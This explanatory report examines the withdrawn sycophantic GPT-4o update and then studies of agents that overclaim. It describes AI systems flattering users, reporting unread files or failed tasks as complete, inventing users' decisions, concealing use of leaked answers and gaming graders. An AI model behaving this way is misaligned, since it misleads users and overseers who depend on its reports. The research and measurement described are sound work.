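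OpenAI also did not explain where its primary reward signal came from. If it came from a reward model trained on hired annotators' choices, the incident would suggest that annotator feedback had limited the sycophancy that user feedback encouraged. If it came from written rules or another model's judgements, the incident would provide no evidence about annotator feedback.

### Why the checks missed it

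Before a launch, OpenAI ran the new model on fixed sets of prompts covering maths, coding, chat and personality. It also ran safety tests, most of which checked whether a malicious user could get harmful help. OpenAI had tests for hallucination and deception too, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch. No launch test measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, discourages it.

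The results on the fixed prompts generally looked good, and so did those of the A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The measures included thumbs ratings, choices between two replies and how much people used ChatGPT. Thumbs ratings were also part of the training reward, so a model that had learned to earn them by flattering people would be expected to do well in the test. The good result was therefore poor evidence that the model had improved in any other way.

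Only hands-on testing by OpenAI's own specialists raised doubts. Some said the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the positive test results and launched the model because the users who tried it liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

The two main accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, published in *The New York Times*. Three employees told them that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy before the launch. Both accounts could be true if the concern never reached the formal review, but OpenAI would still have had more warning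 than its post suggests.

Some experts were astonished that OpenAI had no sycophancy test, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022. But that test, the opinion questions by Perez and colleagues, might not have caught this problem, because a model could start praising every business plan without siding with users' opinions more often than before. OpenAI needed to test for excessive praise and for support of harmful decisions, using conversations like those its users had.

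### A later account of the cause

Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe how OpenAI chose the update. Engineers built many versions of GPT-4o, kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried those on users. The winning version was known internally as HH. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. By then, the return rate had become an important measure at OpenAI.

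This selection can favour flattery even if no reward does. It works like best-of-N selection, but among whole models instead of single responses. If users like flattery and the candidates differ in how much they flatter, choosing the users' favourite will tend to select a flattering model. HH may have been pushed towards flattery first in training and then in the choice between versions.

After the launch, several teams examined what had gone into HH and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked, according to the same report. This diagnosis is firmer than OpenAI's early assessment, and it identifies only user feedback as the cause. But the report doesn't describe any experiment that supports it, so the diagnosis may rest on the same kind of reasoning as the earlier explanation.

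OpenAI restored a version from late March called GG. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote during the incident that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them, which complicates the diagnosis. They report that OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

If the thumbs reward was new in HH, it can't explain why GG was also sycophantic, so something else must have contributed, such as earlier training or earlier selection between versions. But the two posts leave some doubt about how new the signal was. The first says OpenAI normally uses thumbs ratings to teach its models, while the second describes the reward based on them as an addition in this update. GG may have learned from the same ratings in another way.

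### Approval without a measure of correctness

The incident is good evidence that a model can win approval in a company's tests and still be worse by the company's own standards. It involved a product with hundreds of millions of users and a developer with strong reasons to avoid the embarrassment, so it isn't open to the usual objection to laboratory results, that no real developer would train a model that way.

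The update is weaker evidence that feedback training makes models more convincing without making them more correct. OpenAI did not publish the A/B results, so how much approval rose is unknown. It also did not publish a comparison of how often HH and GG answered factual questions correctly. Altman said the update improved both intelligence and personality, and HH had been among the best candidates on intelligence tests. HH could have been more accurate than GG on maths and facts while giving worse advice.

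It is also unclear whether HH convinced people. Many users recognised the flattery and complained at once. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and publicised the model's answer that it "has potential". Users in the A/B test had reacted differently, perhaps because people more easily believe praise for their own ideas until they learn that the model praises everyone's. Those who complained may also have been a vocal minority. Most users might have continued to like the model, which would make the problem harder to detect from ratings.

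ChatGPT's agreeableness had much more serious consequences for some people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases are evidence that withdrawing HH did not solve the problem. They can't be attributed to HH itself, which was in general use for only a few days.

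### Sycophancy testing after the update

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also said it would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good and the evidence was only qualitative. It said it would release some updates first to volunteers who wanted to give direct feedback.

OpenAI did not commit in either post to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward. In the first, it said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, much as Liang and colleagues did when they asked shoppers for ratings after the outcome. How well this works depends on how satisfaction is measured. Daily return visits cover a longer period than a thumbs-up, but HH had done well on those too.

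The first published sycophancy scores came with GPT-5 in August 2025. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy during training and used the scores as a reward signal. It then tested the finished models on a fixed set of messages that resembled real use and could elicit a bad response. In the table, lower scores are better.

| Model | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|
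| Most recent GPT-4o | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, fast version | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 0.040 |

In early A/B tests on real traffic, the fast version gave sycophantic replies 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. The real-traffic measurement is more persuasive because it didn't depend on messages that OpenAI had chosen. But a model trained to lower a sycophancy score should do well on similar tests, and may still be sycophantic in ways the score misses. The tests also compared the fast version with the latest GPT-4o, not with HH, so they don't show how sycophantic the withdrawn update was.

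On prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations, replies from GPT-5's fast version were also 44% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a major factual error. A language model with web access graded the replies, and human checkers agreed with it on 75% of claims. OpenAI's staff reviewed the disagreements and found that the model tended to catch more real errors than the people did. The results show that one model can improve on both sycophancy and accuracy, but not that reducing sycophancy made GPT-5 more accurate, because it differed from GPT-4o in many other ways.

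Some users disliked the change and said that GPT-5 felt cold. OpenAI soon made it warmer, with touches such as "Good question", and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, according to a statement quoted in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*. The statement gave no figures, which would have been useful because Ibrahim and colleagues later found that warmth alone can increase errors and agreement with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year, so OpenAI still had commercial reasons to train on approval.

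Published measures of sycophancy then became scarce. In October 2025, OpenAI released tests of how ChatGPT responds to signs of mental illness and to unhealthy emotional attachment, and it made both part of its standard pre-launch review starting with GPT-5.1 in November. The attachment test covers some of the most serious harms, but a model could pass it and still tell a user that a hopeless business plan is brilliant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) and the safety sections of its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) give no sycophancy score. The table of contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists sections on hallucination and on deceiving users, but none on sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy privately.

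For GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI also tested the model on past conversations in which users had reported a factual error. This is a more careful use of user feedback than rewarding a model for thumbs-up ratings, because the reports only select the test questions and a model with web access judges the new answers. But users report only the errors they notice, so the test will tend to leave out the errors that convinced them.

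OpenAI may have more evidence about the April update. On 12 June 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed the company for records on sycophancy, user retention and other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). The most informative records would be the A/B results for HH and GG, and any tests of the two models' accuracy or of versions trained without the thumbs reward.

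## Agents that report failed work as done

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by editing files and running commands. It may work for hours before it sends a short report. An agent overclaims when it reports that work is done, checked or successful but the record of its work shows otherwise. Users may never look at that record, so overclaiming can be harder for them to notice than the flattery in GPT-4o's replies, which many users complained about.

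Evaluators can approve failed work when an agent reports it as done, just as they approved faulty programs that passed their tests. These false reports are easier to study than most convincing errors because the software that runs an agent usually keeps a transcript of every command and its output.

### Comparing a report with the record

A researcher checks an agent's report by comparing each claim about the work with the part of the transcript that would support it. If the agent writes that all tests pass, the transcript should show a test run on the finished code with no failures. When a claim is false or unsupported, the transcript can also help explain how the agent came to make it.

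| "All tests pass" is | What the transcript contains |
|---|---|
| Mistaken | A test run whose output the agent misread |
| Unchecked | No test run |
| Knowingly false | A failed run, and reasoning in which the agent acknowledges the failure |

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* makes similar distinctions in its instructions to Claude Opus 5, which judged transcripts of real coding sessions. In one example, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working", although the page was behind a login and the agent couldn't see it. The agent had written the link and seen the update go live, so the claim may well have been true, but the agent hadn't checked it.

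In a worse example, a tool that should have collected the user's decisions returned an empty answer sixteen times. The agent filled in the answers itself, saved them as the user's decisions and presented a summary. But it also attributed choices to the user in its private reasoning, so the transcript doesn't prove that it knew they were invented.

The hardest thing to establish is whether an agent knows its report is false. Anthropic examined the internal activations of Claude Mythos 5 and concluded that the model sometimes knowingly fabricates the content of missing inputs. But the company also cautions against relying on its translations of activations into words as accounts of what a model is thinking. Most researchers therefore set intent aside and check only whether the record supports the agent's claim.

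The share of reports found to overclaim depends heavily on where researchers set the threshold. Across SWE-chat, a public collection of real coding sessions, the judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions. Severe overclaims were those that were flagrant or had serious consequences, and the judge was told not to count honest mistakes as severe. A second model then argued the agent's side in each severe case. Studies with a lower threshold find far more overclaiming.

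### Reviews that left files unread

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that claimed to have reviewed all the files they received had actually done so, which is fairly easy to check. They gave 12 models five jobs: planning a software team's work, vetting mathematical proofs, auditing a billing service's security, reviewing infrastructure settings, and deciding whether a payments service was ready for release. The prompts did not pressure the agents to lie, and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. Every set of files was small enough for each model to take in at once.

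A program counted a file as touched if the agent had seen at least one line that appeared in no other file. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the agent's report with the lists of touched and untouched files. Each model did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the jobs. These are the results for six of the models and for all 1,140 runs.

| Model | Touched every file | Admitted a gap | Didn't mention the gap | Claimed a complete review |
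|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 3% | 31% | 44% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 43% | 10% | 5% | 42% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

In 68% of runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 80% of those runs, it either claimed a complete review or did not mention what it had skipped. False claims and omissions need separate columns, because counting only explicit false claims would make Grok look like the most honest model in the table, even though 62% of its runs ended with a misleading report, compared with 36% for Opus 5.

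Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of these defects, while agents that had touched every file missed 32%. The extra misses came from unread files, because agents reported a defect 83% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to spot it and 2% of the time when they hadn't. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects (77%), so the false claim didn't cause the misses, but it does harm by giving the user no reason to look again.

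In a further 1,200 runs, the researchers either required or forbade six of the models to use subagents, which are agents that the main agent starts and gives part of the work to. Requiring subagents raised the share of complete reviews in both the Claude and GPT families. But when a review was incomplete, Claude models misled the user more often with subagents than without them, and GPT models did so nearly every time in both conditions.

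These rates are not typical of agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs long and intricate partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce overclaiming, and they refined most of the design by testing it on Claude Opus models. Five jobs are also a narrow sample, even when agents repeat each one many times.

### Failed tasks reported as successes

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compares the agent's closing message with the final state of the database in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from a benchmark called tau2-bench. A program checked whether the database ended up as it should have. In 1,730 conversations it hadn't, and in 616 of those the agent told the customer that the job was done, for example that a refund had gone through.

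That is 36% of failures but only 6% of all conversations. Among the eight models, the share of failures reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model reasoned before it answered, but in the failed cases its reasoning tended to be an argument that the action should have worked, without a check that it had.

Advani identified false successes by searching the closing messages for phrases such as "successfully" and "all set". People who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them. The method could still count some truthful messages as false successes. For example, an agent might cancel the wrong booking and truthfully tell the customer that it "has been cancelled".

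A second benchmark, AppWorld, avoids that problem because agents record either "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. Agents recorded "success" in 76% of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status. This figure leaves out 3,120 runs in which the agent recorded nothing, and it comes from old models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo.

In tau2-bench, false successes made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system. An agent may be less likely to claim success when the customer can see that nothing has changed, or the customer may be telling the agent that the fix hasn't worked. Only the telecom tasks gave the customer this ability, so the difference could also come from something else about telecom.

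### Reports in ordinary coding work

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 sessions from real projects for moments when a developer corrected an agent or pushed back. In 22.58% of the 16,118 episodes they found, the agent had reported inaccurately on its own work.

This percentage is a share of episodes, not sessions. It amounts to about 3,640 episodes, or 18 for every 100 sessions, and some sessions contained several. The method also misses every false report that the developer believed or quietly worked around, and those reports are the most important ones for judging whether agents convince people.

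Tang and colleagues report that inaccurate reports made up a growing share of problems between February 2025 and April 2026, while problems per message became less common overall. The share can grow even if inaccurate reports become rarer. For example, if inaccurate reports fell from 20 to 15 per thousand messages and other problems fell from 80 to 45, the share would rise from 20% to 25%. The growth was not statistically significant within either code-editor sessions or command-line sessions. Command-line sessions had more inaccurate reports and became more common over the period, which may account for part of the trend.

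Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, selected cases from SWE-chat in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. An admission alone is weak evidence, because released models often give up right answers when a user objects. The researchers therefore compared each claim with the transcript, and set aside 56 claims that they couldn't settle this way.

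That left 339 claims, of which 235 (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved. Another 45 misreported a number, an action or the result of a check, 42 gave a faulty technical explanation, and 28 credited work to the wrong file, version or source. A few claims belong to more than one group. Users are more likely to challenge a claim of success when something visibly doesn't work, so overstated success may make up a smaller share of the false claims that nobody challenged.

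In one case, an agent had to update a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes waiting for approval. It merged the changes, ran 225 tests that all passed, uploaded the result and reported "Done." The user replied that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent tried uploading to a different branch and saw no change. It then found that it had been uploading to the project's main repository, while the pull request drew on a contributor's separate copy. It uploaded the work to that copy and checked that the pull request had updated.

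| What the agent reported or implied | What the transcript shows |
|---|---|
| It had merged the changes | True |
| The tests passed | True |
| It had uploaded the result | True, but to the wrong repository |
| The job was done | False |

Nothing in this account suggests that the agent knew the job was unfinished. It could have found out by looking at the pull request before reporting, as it did after the second attempt, so the claim is best described as unchecked. The true statements made the false one more believable, because a hurried evaluator might have checked the tests and found that they had passed.

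Yang, He and colleagues also measured how common such claims are when nobody has complained. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of 435 work reports (37%) from randomly chosen sessions. This is about twenty times the rate of severe overselling in the same collection of sessions, because it counts any wrong detail in a report rather than only flagrant or damaging claims.

### Developers' own tests

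Earlier models also had this problem. Smyth and colleagues cite studies that found models claiming actions they never took, including an April 2025 investigation of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 by the research organisation Transluce. They also cite a 2026 report by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, documenting agents that fabricated accomplishments or presented them misleadingly.

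Developers now look for this behaviour themselves. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its system cards for the Claude 5 models, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding traffic.

The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a test of honesty in summaries of coding work. Anthropic collected transcripts from earlier training runs in which a model had misled the user at the end, despite clear signs of failure in the transcript, such as failing tests or missing features. It gave each transcript to the model under test as if it were that model's own work, and asked for a summary. Some requests were neutral, and others began by praising the work. Anthropic counted a summary as dishonest if the model didn't volunteer the failures.

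Anthropic states that earlier Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time, and that Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Opus 4.8 but much better than all the others. Digital Applied (2026), a website that analysed the card, reports rates of 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6, 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8.

Fable 5 did very well on Anthropic's test, but in Smyth and colleagues' reviews it falsely claimed completeness in 39 of the 53 runs where it had left files unread. In Anthropic's test, the model only has to report a failure that already appears in the transcript, whereas in a file review the agent has to notice something it didn't do. Newer Claude models seem to have become much better at reporting visible failures, but not necessarily at checking whether there are any. Anthropic also warns that its transcripts are shorter than those with similar failures in real use.

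Anthropic also tested models on tasks where they came across leaked answers that they weren't supposed to use. When the instructions described using leaked information as cheating, every Claude model tested became less likely to mention using it in its final explanation. Most of the models did disclose it when asked directly. Careless omissions shouldn't become more common because the instructions call the behaviour cheating, so at least some of these look like more than carelessness.

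Progress also isn't steady. Anthropic's review of Claude Sonnet 5's training found a clear increase in fabricated information, especially when a task didn't provide enough detail. In one case, the model was asked for the price of three water heaters and told to reply with only a number. It had no access to the catalogue and wrote in its reasoning that it was speculating, but it answered $8,400. Anthropic describes the later Mythos 5.1 as "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models", but that finding concerns instructions to assert things the model knows to be false, not its reports on its own work.

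### Four possible causes

Feedback training could cause overclaiming if the people or models that give the rewards believe false reports. But training on automatic tests could also cause it, and so could processes without rewards. These explanations make different predictions.

| Possible cause | Where overclaiming should appear |
|---|---|
| Rewards from tests | After training on tests, mainly on tasks harder than the training tasks |
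| Rewards from graders who read the report | After training with those graders, mainly about work they couldn't check |
| Imitation of confident reports | After SFT, before any rewards |
| Lost context | In long runs, with agents forgetting finished work as well as unfinished work |

A test suite gives the same score whatever the agent writes in its report. If an agent passes 90% of its training tasks and always ends with "All done", that report is true 90% of the time and accompanies every reward. When the agent fails, it scores zero whether or not it admits the failure, so the training doesn't teach it to write anything else. The habit does little harm until the agent is given harder tasks and fails more often. Smyth and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns something that matches the intended goal in training but differs from it later.

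A grader who reads the agent's report can encourage false reports by rewarding them more than honest ones. Advani's results suggest that some model graders would do this. Five judge models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read conversations and estimated whether the agent had completed the task. When the agent had failed in two conversations but admitted it in only one, the judges gave the better score to the conversation with the false claim in 70–82% of pairs, depending on the judge and its instructions.

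Suppose a reward preferred false successes to honest failures that often, and every pair was equally close. An agent that initially claimed success on 30% of its failed tasks would then end up claiming it on 50% to 66% of them, according to Shapira and colleagues' formula with β at only 1.

An agent could learn to overclaim without being rewarded for it during its own training, by imitating earlier models that overclaimed in the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data they wrote. The most innocent explanation is that the agent doesn't have the failure in its context. It may have lost sight of an early failure after hours of work, or received only a subagent's summary that omits the failure.

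### What the evidence suggests about the cause

Lost context probably explains some false reports but not most. In Anthropic's summary test, the transcripts were short and clearly showed the failures, yet the earlier Claude models left them out more than half the time. In the file reviews, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed completeness about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. If agents were only losing track of a few files, the claim should come mostly from the second group. Lost context could explain why misleading reports rose when Claude models had to use subagents, since the main agent saw less of the work.

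Training on tests can't be the only cause either, because the AppWorld models date from before reinforcement learning on agents' tasks became common, and they reported most of their failures as successes. Task difficulty doesn't show which kind of reward is responsible. Smyth and colleagues point out that METR found the most cheating on its hardest tasks, but either kind of reward could explain this, since pretending saves the most effort on those tasks. In AppWorld, however, agents claimed success in 88% of failures on the easiest tasks and 70% on the hardest.

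Other evidence points more directly to graders. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts which looked successful. Anthropic found signs in Mythos 5's internal activations that the model sometimes considers how to satisfy a grader, mostly in training tasks where the grader had exploitable flaws. One effect was that the model stressed how well it was following instructions. Anthropic also saw Sonnet 5 submit answers that its reasoning hadn't reached. In one case it chose 300 as the "SAFEST bet" after weighing a rigorous answer against the small, tidy one it thought the question intended.

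Yang, He and colleagues describe two earlier examples from outside coding. A model called Qwen-AgentWorld, trained to predict what software tools would return, learned to add assurances of success to its predictions. This raised its scores from a model judge without making the predictions more accurate. An assistant trained by a method called SALMON began to end its answers by calling them helpful or perfect, until the developers added a rule against it. In another experiment they cite, however, persuasive responses with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons judged by a version of GPT-4.

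These examples make it plausible that training on approval teaches agents to overclaim. But the graders were mostly programs and models, so the examples are weak evidence about the effect of human approval, except where a person would make the same mistake as the grader. A developer who reads only the agent's final report may well make that mistake.

Smyth and colleagues, Advani, Tang and colleagues, and Yang, He and colleagues measured how often agents overclaim, but they tested finished models and didn't compare a model before and after feedback training. Their high rates are evidence that agents produce convincing false reports, but not that feedback training made those reports more common. Smyth and colleagues state that testing the cause was beyond their scope. Tang and colleagues suggest that rewards may favour working code and claims of completion over honest reporting, but they couldn't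 determine any cause from the conversation for 48% of the inaccurate reports. The drop from 65.2% to 4.6% between two Claude models shows that the rate can differ greatly from one model to another, but not which part of training was responsible.

Researchers could run the same file reviews on an open model's checkpoints from each stage of training. They could then train copies of the SFT checkpoint with different rewards: one from tests alone, one from a grader who reads only the report, and one from a grader who also reads the transcript. If overclaiming rose only in the copy whose grader read just the report, the likely cause would be approval without checking. If overclaiming was already common in the SFT checkpoint, imitation would be a better explanation. Researchers would need to measure the share of *unfinished* runs with a misleading report, because a copy that finished more of its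 work would have fewer occasions to overclaim.

### Paying for honest failure

Showing the grader the transcript should help, whatever the original cause. Yang, He and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports from their random sample and the work that preceded them. When simply asked to find unfaithful claims, the model caught 60% of the ones that human annotators had marked. A more careful procedure, built around the types of false claim the researchers had found, caught 87%, and about 9% of the claims it flagged were false alarms. Advani's judges did much worse, even with a full description of the task, but they were older models and had a different job.

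Better detection alone wouldn't remove the incentive to report falsely. Suppose a grader catches 87% of false reports, an accepted report earns 1, and both a caught report and an honest admission of failure earn 0. A false report then earns 0.13 on average, still more than an honest admission. The developer has to reward the admission or penalise the false claim, much as the three-way reward for factual questions does. But if admitting failure earns 0.2, an agent does better to give up at once on any task where its chance of success is below 20%.

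According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI tried something similar after o3, training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting that they couldn't complete them. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still misled the user in 94% of the reviews they left incomplete. This doesn't show that the training failed, because recognising an impossible task is different from admitting to having skipped part of a tedious one. Measuring how much the training helped would require a version of GPT-5.6 without it.
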